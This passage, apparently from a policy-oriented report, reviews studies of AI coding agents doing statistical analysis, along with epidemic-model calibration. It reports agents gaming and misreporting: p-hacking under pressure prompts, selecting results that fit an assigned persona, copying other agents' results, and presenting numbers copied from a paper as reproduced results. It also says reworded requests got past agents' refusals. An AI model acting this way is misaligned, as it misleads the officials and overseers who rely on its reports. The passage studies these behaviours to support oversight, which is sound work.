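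Even among the approved analyses, estimates for the television news dataset ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and how the agent combined different election years. Similar patterns appeared in the other two datasets.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some agents got a neutral prompt, while others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. A fourth group was told to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support, and a fifth was also told to succeed by any means and not to mention this in the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the agents told it was probably false and the most heavily pressured agents by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming trial. Only telling an agent what to expect made a much smaller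 difference. The choice of language model also changed the verdicts considerably, mainly in the football and programming data.

The auditor narrowed the gap but did not close it. It rejected 57% of the runs under the most extreme prompt, compared with 23% under the neutral one. Suppose an overseer thinks an analysis is equally likely to have come from either prompt. If it passes the audit, the chance that it came from the extreme prompt is still 43/(43 + 77), or 36%. The auditor also had the full transcript, whereas most officials have only the report.

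The pass rates also need some caution because the auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. Sonnet may have done better work, but the experiment cannot rule out that the auditor favoured a style like its own.

Bertran and colleagues also used the same agents more constructively, giving them the written specification of one human team from the football study and letting them settle whatever it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the unwritten choices had not mattered much in that case. A reviewer in a ministry could do the same with a report's methods section. If the reruns scatter widely, the section omits something that affects the answer, and the reviewer can find out which choices the agents made differently.

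### When one choice explains most of the disagreement

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on Menkveld's. They gave 150 Claude Code agents about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for a large American stock fund. Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 of the agents and Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed between 2015 and 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Menkveld's human teams put in roughly 27 person-years.

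Gao and Xiao then worked out how much of the variation between agents a single choice could explain. Spreads in the table are interquartile ranges in percentage points per year.

| What the agents measured | Spread of estimates | Most influential choice | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | logarithms or levels | 88% |
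| Realised spread (the dealer's gross profit) | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | logarithms or levels | 21% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | which measure of impact | 62% |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty measured it in shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both groups were right, because the fund's price had roughly doubled. The middle half of the estimates spanned only 0.25 percentage points in the dollar group and 0.11 in the share group.

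This looks very different from the immigration study, where Breznau and colleagues could explain less than 5% of the variation. Unlike human teams, agents that make the same main choice seem to do nearly everything else alike. That can make an overseer's job easier, because once she knows the disagreement is about dollars or shares, she can ask which one the policy question is about and doesn't have to judge which agents are more competent.

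But 95% is the highest of the six figures. For market efficiency and the realised spread, the most influential choice explained less than a fifth of the variation. Some influential choices are also much harder to spot than the choice between dollars and shares. One way to measure market efficiency is autocorrelation, which shows how well one price movement predicts the next. Agents that used its absolute value found a typical change of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6%. Few officials would notice that step in a report or know to ask about it.

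### Peer review and imitation

Review barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates, although it ought to have narrowed it if one analysis were clearly best. In the second stage of the experiment, two AI reviewers sent each agent written criticism of its report, and the agent could revise its work. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the revisions moved an estimate towards the median and 36% moved it away. Each reviewer had found different faults in different reports, and correcting them did not move the estimates in a common direction.

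In the third stage, every agent saw the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest, and this time many of the agents converged. Four of the five reports measured price impact in the same way, and the share of agents using that measure rose from 56% to 99%. The spread of those estimates fell by 80%, and by as much as 99% within some groups of agents that used the same measure.

The agents' choices of how to measure trading volume suggest that they were copying. Two of the top reports measured it in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure. Gao and Xiao see no analytical reason for these switches. The overall spread of volume estimates did not shrink, and the spread for market efficiency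 more than doubled because agents adopted the measure in the top reports but computed it in different ways.

Menkveld's human teams gradually narrowed their spread by 47% between their independent analyses in the first stage and their final estimates in the fourth. The comparison with agents is loose, since the data and most of the hypotheses were different. Gao and Xiao also tested only one round of review with simple prompts, so a better-designed review might do more. Still, an agency that lets its agents read each other's work cannot treat their later agreement as independent confirmation. Agents may also read each other's work without being invited to. In trial runs where Gao and Xiao had not isolated them, some found and copied other agents' results.

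### Agents compared with the human teams

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, could compare agents with people directly because they used the original finance data and hypotheses. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 human teams and ran it 158 times. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from showing the model the trades, so it wrote its code from a description of the data, and the researchers ran that code on their own computers.

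Huang and colleagues use "AI error" to mean any difference between the AI results and the human ones, whether or not the humans were right. The table gives the width of the middle half and the middle 80% of estimates, in percentage points per year.

| Hypothesis about | Middle half, humans | Middle half, AI | Middle 80%, humans | Middle 80%, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
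| Realised spread | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' realised spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that AI results are generally less dispersed than those of human teams, but this depends on how much of the distribution is compared. The middle 80% of estimates was narrower for AI on five of the six hypotheses, while the middle half was narrower on only three. The AI runs mostly lacked the extreme estimates that some human teams produced, but their more ordinary estimates were not consistently closer together.

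To find out why the results differed, Huang and colleagues matched each analysis to the closest path on a grid of common choices that Menkveld's team had built from the human analyses. The grid has 1,440 paths for market efficiency. They then scored each option by multiplying its effect on the median estimate by the difference between the share of AI runs and the share of human teams that chose it.

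The choice of statistical model had the highest score. All 158 AI runs estimated change by fitting a trend line through the data, compared with 36% of the human teams. Most of the other human teams averaged the relative change from one period to the next. On the grid, choosing a trend line raises the median estimate by 2.22 points. Multiplying that by 0.64, the difference in how often the two groups chose it, gives a score of about 1.4 points. Overall, the median for market efficiency was +3.5% a year on the AI paths and −4.8% on the human paths. The medians of the submitted estimates were much closer, at −0.2% for the AI runs and −1.1% for the human teams, so the grid probably overstates the practical difference.

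For the two hypotheses that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, about a third of human teams removed or capped outliers, but no AI run did. A health agency that relied on agents might find that none of them had questioned an implausible spike in reported cases, because they leave such values alone by default.

Here the agents' usual choices also avoided a mistake. Averaging daily percentage changes and compounding the average over a year can badly misstate a trend. A series that alternates between 10 and 20 has no trend, yet its changes of +100% and −50% average +25% a day. Analysis paths that combined daily data with relative changes produced much of the extreme tail in the human teams' results on market efficiency, and no AI run took such a path. Because the agents did better by departing from the human teams in this case, Huang and colleagues do not say which side was right overall.

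The AI runs varied far more than people did on only one hypothesis, clients' use of market orders, and that case shows the risk of relying on a list of known choices. When Huang and colleagues replaced each AI estimate with the one from its closest path on the grid, the middle half of the estimates had the same value. The original spread must therefore have come from something outside the list, perhaps from coding differences that the model might have detected if it could have seen the data.

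### Whether agents explore more widely than people

Studies give different answers, partly because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used a narrower set of methods, and three other OpenAI models behaved similarly. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of Menkveld's human teams favoured. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year.

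Holtdirk and colleagues found more similarity between agents and people. They had Claude Opus 4.7 analyse each study five times, and the range of its estimates varied from study to study in broadly the same way as the range among the Multi100 analysts. This suggests that agents can help identify which questions are sensitive to the choice of analysis. It doesn't show that agents and people make the same choices, or that their estimates vary for the same reasons. Bertran and colleagues also report human-like disagreement among their agents, but say nobody yet knows how far the agents' choices overlap with human analysts' choices.

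Huang and colleagues' method may also make the agents look narrower than they are. Their grid includes only choices that human teams made, so it can show that an agent did not use a human method but not that it used a method no human team tried. This could matter, because *ForkSCOPE* found many agent choices outside a fixed list. There is solid evidence that common human methods were absent from the AI runs, but it is not yet well established that agents explore less overall.

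### What agreement among agents is worth

Many agents can agree simply because they share habits. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. An official who polled only those agents would have seen near-unanimity, but 80% of the 50 Opus agents measured volume in dollars, which gives a trend in the opposite direction. For market efficiency, all the Opus agents chose one measure and 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another, though the same company makes both models.

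A simple formula shows how quickly shared habits reduce the value of extra agents. Suppose the errors in any two agents' estimates have a correlation of r. The average of n agents is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With r at 0.3, a hundred agents are worth about three independent ones. With r at 0.8, they are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured r for policy questions, and it surely varies from one to another, but running more copies of the same model cannot raise the total above 1/r.

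Agreement with a published result can also be misleading. On the 82 studies analysed by both Holtdirk and colleagues' model and human reanalysts, the model reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the humans. Its estimates correlated moderately with the original ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the human reanalysts' (0.11). The model had read the original paper and been told to test its central claim, so Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that it may have followed the paper's approach more closely without being more accurate. Some of these studies may also have been in its training data. If a reviewer gives an agent the ministry's report along with the data, the agent's answer may match the report partly because the report influenced it.

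Using models from several developers should help, since their tendencies differ. So should withholding the original answer and keeping the agents from seeing one another's work. None of this removes tendencies that all the models share, such as favoring trend lines, so an overseer learns more from comparing the agents' methods than from counting how many agree. Agreement among thirty agents that ran nearly the same regression mostly shows that the regression can be repeated, whereas two agents that reach the same estimate with different samples and statistical models provide some independent support for it.

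## Experiments that push agents toward a wanted answer

It is unclear from the human data whether analysts lean towards answers they like. Experiments that give agents a belief or a goal should be easier to interpret, but their results so far look contradictory. In one experiment, telling agents what to believe did not change their estimates. In another, agents with opposite beliefs reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The experiments' designs probably explain much of the conflict.

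### Asking for the result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, gave two agents data from four political science papers that had reported null results. They ran 640 sessions using eight prompts, which ranged from neutral requests to hints at a direction to explicit requests for p-hacking. According to Miao and colleagues, neutral and directional prompts shifted the estimates only modestly, while explicit ones could inflate them. The agents refused some explicit requests, but rewording got past some of the refusals. Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard for an agency, because an analyst who wants a particular result can reword the request and leave the first attempt out of the report.

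Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found larger shifts with milder wording. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, so they knew the mergers' true effect. After the mergers, prices rose gradually by 7 to 10% in three departments and not at all in the other three, an average increase of about 4.2% by the end. A sound regression that pools all departments and months gives 1.8%, because it includes months before the effect had built up.

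Allen and Peterson gave these data to fourteen models from four companies, with one of three requests each time. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that hospitals" and named the wanted result, which was a price rise in one and no price rise in the other. They ran each combination of model and request 15 or 30 times and repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 responses in all.

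The negative prompt, which asked for no price rise, strongly reduced the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the more accurate models under the neutral prompt. A ministry that hopes to hear that a merger did no harm could get that answer with a sentence most people would consider harmless. Allen and Peterson also conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, so an agency that buys the most capable model may get the one whose estimates are easiest to shift. That conclusion is less secure than the shift itself, because they tested only fourteen models and measured instability as the share of a model's neutral estimate that disappears under the negative prompt, a ratio that is unreliable when the neutral estimate is small.

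Differences in the data may explain why directional wording had more influence here than in Asher and colleagues' sessions. The papers used in those sessions had found no effect, so a biased agent would have had to produce one from data that showed almost none. In the hospital data, an agent given the negative prompt only had to miss a real effect, which a crude analysis misses anyway because the effect builds up slowly in half the departments.

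Bertran and colleagues also found that asking for supporting specifications within conventional practice led to nearly as many rejected runs as openly encouraging p-hacking. Their auditor rejected 53% of runs under the first prompt and 57% under the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 41% and 48%, compared with 5% under the neutral prompt.

### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* distinguishes two layers of an analysis that a prompt could bias. The design layer consists of the choices that produce the estimates, such as the countries in the sample and the statistical method. The verdict layer is the step from those estimates to a conclusion. For example, an agent might decide that the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six coefficients are negative and significant.

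Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) analysed the immigration data from Breznau and colleagues' study of 73 human teams. Each agent ran the analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. In each run, it had to write a plan before doing any analysis, follow it as written, and then choose between "support", "lack of support" and "not testable". The instructions mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect and told the agent not to tune its results.

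Under the default prompt, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates, and few runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. Claude Code was the most thorough, averaging 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams.

In the second prompt, the agent was told that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. Both agents' average estimates went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a negligible change and away from the prompted view. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

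The paper also reports that the belief changed the agents' methods. Claude Code tended to include more countries, and Codex more often added country and year effects. But none of these individual shifts was statistically detectable with 20 runs, and the two agents' shifts were uncorrelated. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between any two batches of runs.

The third prompt asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

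| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, default | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its estimates hardly moved, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* concludes that the bias lies in interpretation rather than estimation. This seems to understate the possible bias in the estimates. The increase from 18.7% to 26.0% is within the noise for 20 runs, but it is a relative increase of about two fifths. More importantly, the percentages cover every model the agent fitted, not just the ones it relied on in its conclusion. An agent told to select favourable results can take them from an unchanged pool, so a complete log of a specification search would show the same pattern.

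Missing decision rules seem to explain only a small part of the reversal, although the paper attributes it mainly to them. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 default plans specified in advance what would count as support, compared with eight of the 20 confirmatory plans. Eighteen confirmatory runs supported the hypothesis, so at least ten of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one must have supported it. None of the 11 default runs with a rule did.

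Writing down a rule apparently helped little because the agent stopped applying it. The agent quoted a rule from the plan in only two confirmatory conclusions, down from ten by default. One run concluded that there was support because 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the right direction, a criterion it introduced afterwards. Another relied on a loose count of estimates instead of the test its main specification called for, which was not significant. An overseer can prevent this fairly easily by applying the planned rule to the estimates herself, or with a few lines of code, instead of accepting the agent's conclusion.

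The same prompt had little effect on Codex, although five of its 20 plans would accept a significant effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants as support for the hypothesis, compared with only one default plan. Accepting either gives the hypothesis two chances to succeed. The split between estimates and verdicts was therefore found in only one agent, with one prompt and one dataset, as the paper acknowledges.

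### When the agent can read the expected answer

A related experiment gave agents a published result to aim for. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. In each task, an agent tries to reproduce a finding from the original data and code. Ten of the tasks lack necessary materials, and the right answer for those is that the result can't be reproduced. The researchers tested Claude Code on Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.3-Codex, with three attempts at every task.

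In the confirmatory version of the test, the agent was given the published paper and asked to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the paper's. The table shows how often the agents gave the right answer on the ten impossible tasks.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
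| The same, with the confirmatory instruction | 70% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues present Claude Code's decline from 100% to 70% as an effect of the confirmatory prompt, but in that comparison the agent also gained access to the paper. Access alone was enough to lower Claude Code's score, and adding the instruction raised it by two attempts out of 30. Codex did fairly well with the paper alone, but adding the instruction lowered its score by nine attempts out of 30. When the agents went wrong, they presented numbers copied from the paper as reproduced results.

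Overall benchmark accuracy held steady for Claude Code and rose for Codex, from 65% with the paper alone to 74% with the instruction. Part of the gain is real, because Codex gave up on far fewer tasks. But on the 211 possible tasks, the published number is also the correct answer, so an agent that aims for it will score well whether or not it ran the code faithfully. If a reviewer asks an agent to check a ministry's model and gives it the ministry's report, the agent may report a match even when the files it needs are missing.

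### Opposite beliefs over ten rounds

Miao and colleagues got much larger effects from beliefs, without asking for any particular result. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

- how immigration changes public backing for welfare programmes
- whether drinking coffee is good or bad for people
- whether teenagers' mental health suffers from social media
- whether body weight depends on the balance of two groups of gut bacteria

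For each question, the researchers wrote two personas, short descriptions of scientists with strong opposing views, and assigned each to 20 agents. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, and it could look at all its earlier results before deciding what to try next. After the tenth round it had to choose one of its 100 models as its main finding. At $1.68 a run, the 160 runs would have cost about $270.

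On immigration, the two groups' final estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap between human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it. The agents' opposing answers also looked far more certain, because their z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Opposing personas also diverged on the other three questions, and repeating the immigration experiment with Codex on GPT-5.4 gave a similar gap.

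The 72% figure depends on a debatable benchmark. Miao and colleagues classed a human team as anti-immigration if it had earlier expressed a strong belief that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and as pro-immigration if its belief was weak. But a researcher could well expect this effect and still favour immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl also dispute whether the human data contain an ideological gap.

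The comparison between the two groups of agents does not have this problem. To find out how much of the gap between them came from analytical choices, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any systematic link with attitudes. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points, or 40% of the gap on the real data. Both groups had the same shuffled data, so chance patterns in it cannot explain the difference.

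The logs also show that the bias entered after the first round, in which agents with opposite personas produced nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened each round as the agents reacted to their results. In one pair of runs, both agents found small negative associations between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and added country and year effects. This correction is sensible, but only the agent with an unwelcome result looked for a problem.

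Pro-immigration agents also had about twice the odds of measuring immigration as a yearly flow, which tends to give more positive estimates. The agents' final choice of which model to report widened the gap further. On every question, the model an agent reported fitted its persona better than the average model from its last round. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the total gap.

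### How the biased reports fared in review

Most of these reports looked sound to reviewers. An AI agent first checked each script and corrected the statistical inference where necessary. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 then passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and the results above include only those. Miao and colleagues also had people with PhD-level statistical training judge a sample of 40 reports, with three reviewers for each. At least two reviewers found no major error in 31 of them, or 78%. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas.

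The reviewers had little chance of detecting selection. They saw a summary of one specification, with its sample, variables and method, but not the 99 models the agent had dropped. They were also told that a different defensible choice was not a mistake. Journal referees and ministry reviewers normally see similar information, so the high pass rates suggest that ordinary review could also miss selection.

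They are weaker evidence that the passing reports were correct. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time. Miao and colleagues call the agreement moderate, based on a statistic designed for cases in which most items pass. Still, the AI and human reviewers seem to have agreed more on how lenient to be than on which reports were flawed.

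### Why beliefs mattered in one experiment and not another

Three experiments tested the effect of a belief without an instruction to search for support.

| Experiment | Models | Plan before seeing results | What the agent had to report | Effect of belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Yes | All estimates and a verdict | None detectable |
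| Bertran and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | No | One main test and a verdict | Modest |
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | No | One of 100 models | Large |

Feedback is probably the most important difference. An agent that has to plan before it sees any results cannot react to unwelcome ones, and reacting to results is how the gap grew in Miao and colleagues' experiment. Their first round supports this explanation, because the agents had read their personas but had no earlier results to react to, and the gap was close to zero, much as in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*.

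Requiring the agent to submit exactly one result also matters, because the choice reveals a preference that an average over all 53 models in a run would hide. This requirement cannot be the whole explanation, because by the tenth round the two groups already differed in the average across all the models they had fitted.

The prompts also differed in strength. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* put a short statement of belief before a long protocol that forbade tuning and mentioned an earlier null result. Miao and colleagues' personas stated a belief and also described a scientist who approaches empirical analysis from that perspective and trusts their own judgement about which findings are credible. The instructions repeated "Recall your perspective on this research question" in every round. The gap may therefore have grown partly because of these ten reminders, and the experiment cannot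 separate their effect from that of feedback.

Miao and colleagues compared two opposite personas, while *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compared one belief with no stated belief. If opposite beliefs push estimates equally far in opposite directions, the second comparison would show only half the gap, and 20 runs might be too few to detect it.

Some other explanations look weaker. Freedom to redefine the question cannot account for the whole gap, because agents with opposite personas still diverged after Miao and colleagues had fixed the exact quantity to estimate. The gap also isn't specific to one company's models, since it appeared with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are slightly newer and might resist personas better, though the more capable models in Allen and Peterson's experiment were easier to sway. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give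 one model the same belief throughout and vary only whether it had to plan first and whether it had to pick one result.

For an agency, the practical difference is in how an official works with the agent. If an official with strong views asks for a plan, approves it and then has the agent run it once, her situation is roughly the setup in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. If she spends an afternoon going back and forth with the agent, reminding it what she thinks and asking for one headline number at the end, she has recreated Miao and colleagues' experiment.

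### Newer models

All these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. The closest study to a rerun is by Gunsilius and colleagues, who tested four newer agents on simulated data in which every true effect was zero. They asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", which encourages a significant result but not in any particular direction. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, while the highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

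Under the formula for independent tests, an analyst who reported the best of about 15 tests would get a rate of 54%, and one who reported the best of about 41 would get 88%. Newer models clearly still search for the wanted answer when the prompt rewards it.

The results on real data were less consistent. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 minimum-wage study, asked for the most statistically compelling result, and then reran the agents on resampled versions of the data. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the results looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification regardless of the results.

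On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this correction doesn't restore the 5% error rate, because the agent had already used the data to decide which tests to count. An overseer should therefore give little weight to an agent's assurance that it did not search.

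These tests don't show whether a stated belief still sways the newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that specific findings about agents' behaviour soon go out of date, so their method measures each agent's selection anew.

### Whether an agent's own views could act like a persona

Training may give a model leanings that are not in its prompt. If an assigned belief can bias an analysis, such a leaning might too, and an overseer would not find it by reading the prompt.

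Results from neutral runs can't settle whether Claude Code leans against immigration. Under the default prompt in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, about 19% of its estimates were negative and significant and only 4% were positive and significant, compared with 22% and 19% for the sampled human teams. That imbalance could reflect a view about immigration, but it could also come from Claude Code's choice of method. Its main specification put the stock and the flow of immigrants into the same regression, which none of the sampled human teams did.

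An overseer could test for such a leaning by changing the labels and keeping the numbers. Allen and Peterson did something similar when they turned hospitals into shops, and they found the same overall pattern. For a disputed policy, she could give two sets of agents the same data, but for one set rename "immigrant share" as something neutral, such as "share of households with a landline". If the two sets chose systematically different specifications, she would still have to work out why, since an agent may legitimately use what it knows about immigration to pick control variables. To help separate the two explanations, she could also reverse the sign of the outcome. A leaning towards one conclusion should then push the agents towards different specifications, while sound background knowledge should mostly lead to the same ones.

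## Calibration in epidemic and economic policy models

The experiments on biased agents mostly used regressions, but a health agency deciding whether to close schools will more often get a simulation. An analyst can change the simulation's results by choosing different parameter values that fit past data equally well, and significance tests don't measure how much the results can vary this way.

### Two epidemics with the same early curve

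Suppose the number of infected people is growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, which means it doubles every three and a half days. In the simple model with susceptible, infected and recovered people, nearly everyone is still susceptible at this stage. The growth rate is then

r = τ − γ

where τ is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. People stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the number of people one infected person infects when everybody else is susceptible:

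R0 = τ / γ

To stop the growth, a policy has to bring this number down to 1, so it must cut transmission by 1 − 1/R0.

If people are infectious for 5 days, γ is 0.2, and τ has to be 0.4 to produce the observed growth. R0 is then 2, and transmission must fall by 50%. If people are infectious for 10 days, γ is 0.1 and τ has to be 0.3. R0 is then 3, and transmission must fall by 67%. Every version in the table fits the early data perfectly. The last column gives the new growth rate if the agency adopts measures that cut transmission by 55%.

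| Infectious period | τ | R0 | Cut needed to stop growth | Daily growth after a 55% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.53 | 1.6 | 38% | −0.09 |
| 5 days | 0.40 | 2.0 | 50% | −0.02 |
| 8 days | 0.33 | 2.6 | 62% | +0.02 |
| 10 days | 0.30 | 3.0 | 67% | +0.04 |
| 12 days | 0.28 | 3.4 | 71% | +0.04 |

The epidemic slowly shrinks if the infectious period is 5 days, but keeps growing and doubles about every 20 days if it is 10 days. The agency could project success or failure from the same case counts and the same model.

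Parameters are non-identifiable when different values fit the data equally well. Here the data identify only the difference between τ and γ, and more early case counts would not help. Later in an epidemic, the curve bends as susceptible people run out, and the shape of the bend contains information about each parameter. But changes in testing and behaviour also bend the curve, so the modeller may still be unable to estimate τ and γ separately.

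An ordinary confidence interval can hide all of this. If the analyst estimates the growth rate with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.21 and fixes the infectious period at 5 days, the interval for the required cut runs only from 49% to 51%. Switching to 10 days moves the answer to 67%, far outside that interval, because the interval treats the infectious period as known.

Observing the policy's effects may not settle the matter either. Suppose the agency closes schools and offices and growth falls from 0.2 to −0.02 a day. The drop of 0.22 equals τ times the fractional cut in transmission. The closures cut transmission by 55% if people are infectious for 5 days, and by 73% if they are infectious for 10. Only outside evidence, such as contact tracing that records when people infected one another, can narrow the range, and the analyst then has to choose which tracing study to use.

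### What happened with CovidSim

CovidSim is a simulation from Imperial College London that tracks individuals through households, schools and workplaces. It played an important part in the British government's shift towards suppressing the coronavirus in March 2020. The code has 940 input parameters, but the COVID-19 runs did not use many of them, including numerous vaccination settings.

Researchers later examined 60 of these inputs, narrowed them to the 19 that mattered most, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying the 19 together. Imperial's original report had projected 8,700 deaths for the scenario with stricter controls. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. Relative to their averages, projected deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs in this scenario and about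 twice as much in the other.

Three inputs accounted for roughly half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the assumed effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. This is encouraging because an overseer could reasonably ask for the evidence behind three inputs but not behind all 940.

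Imperial's original projection lay near the lower edge of the middle 68% of the new results. Its position depends on the input ranges the later researchers chose, some of which simply ran 20% either side of Imperial's value. Imperial's modellers had also advised on which inputs to vary. Readers therefore can't tell from the exercise why the modellers picked the original values, including whether they did so to make suppression look effective.

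The new results did not match the actual number of British deaths well in either scenario, although the one with looser controls came closer. Imperial had not claimed to forecast the deaths, and its main message was that the government would need to combine several measures. Still, the mismatch illustrates a limit of varying parameters. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about the form of the model, such as a route of transmission that the modeller left out. Varying the parameters cannot reveal the second kind, so the overseer has to compare the model with independent data or with other models.

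### Did lockdowns work? Two models from one team

Imperial's estimates of how well lockdowns had worked depended heavily on the form of the model. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (Chin, Ioannidis et al., 2020) applied two Imperial models to the same 11 European countries. The first, which the Imperial team published in *Nature*, allows the reproduction number to change only when a government introduces a measure. If infections fall because frightened people stay at home, the model attributes the fall to some measure. The second model ties the reproduction number to Google's data on people's movements and has no separate term for lockdown.

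The table gives the reproduction number around the date of lockdown in five of the countries.

| Country | First model, day before | First model, at lockdown | Second model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

Both models' fits to the daily death counts looked about equally good. In the first, lockdown cut the reproduction number by an average of 80%. In the second, the number had fallen below 1 before lockdown in four of the ten countries that locked down, and to between 1.0 and 1.3 in another three, so these seven countries needed little or no further reduction to bring it below 1. The first model's estimate also depended on which data were used. It fell to 73% when Chin and colleagues added three countries, and to 64% when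 they also moved the end of the study period from early May to mid-July.

Chin and colleagues conclude that the claimed benefits of lockdown appear "grossly exaggerated." It is well established that the results are sensitive to the choice of model, but the comparison doesn't support a conclusion this strong. A reproduction number below 1 on the day of lockdown doesn't show what would have happened without one. People might soon have gone back to work, and some may have stayed at home early because they expected a lockdown. The second model scored better on standard measures of fit that penalise complexity, but a model can match deaths closely and still be wrong about what caused the change. Chin and colleagues also tried a third model that included both movement and government measures. In that model, the effect of lockdown was not statistically significant up to May but was significant up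 to July.

Sweden, which never locked down, exposes another problem with the first model. The published version gave an extra effect to whichever measure came last in each country. In Sweden that was the ban on public events, and the model attributed a 71% reduction in transmission to it, compared with less than 2% for the same kind of ban in the other ten countries. A modeller can date the Swedish ban from the limit of 500 people or from the later limit of 50, and this choice changes which measure came last and gets the extra effect. European governments introduced their measures within days of each other, so modellers could not separate the effects using death counts.

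### A documented choice and an inferred motive

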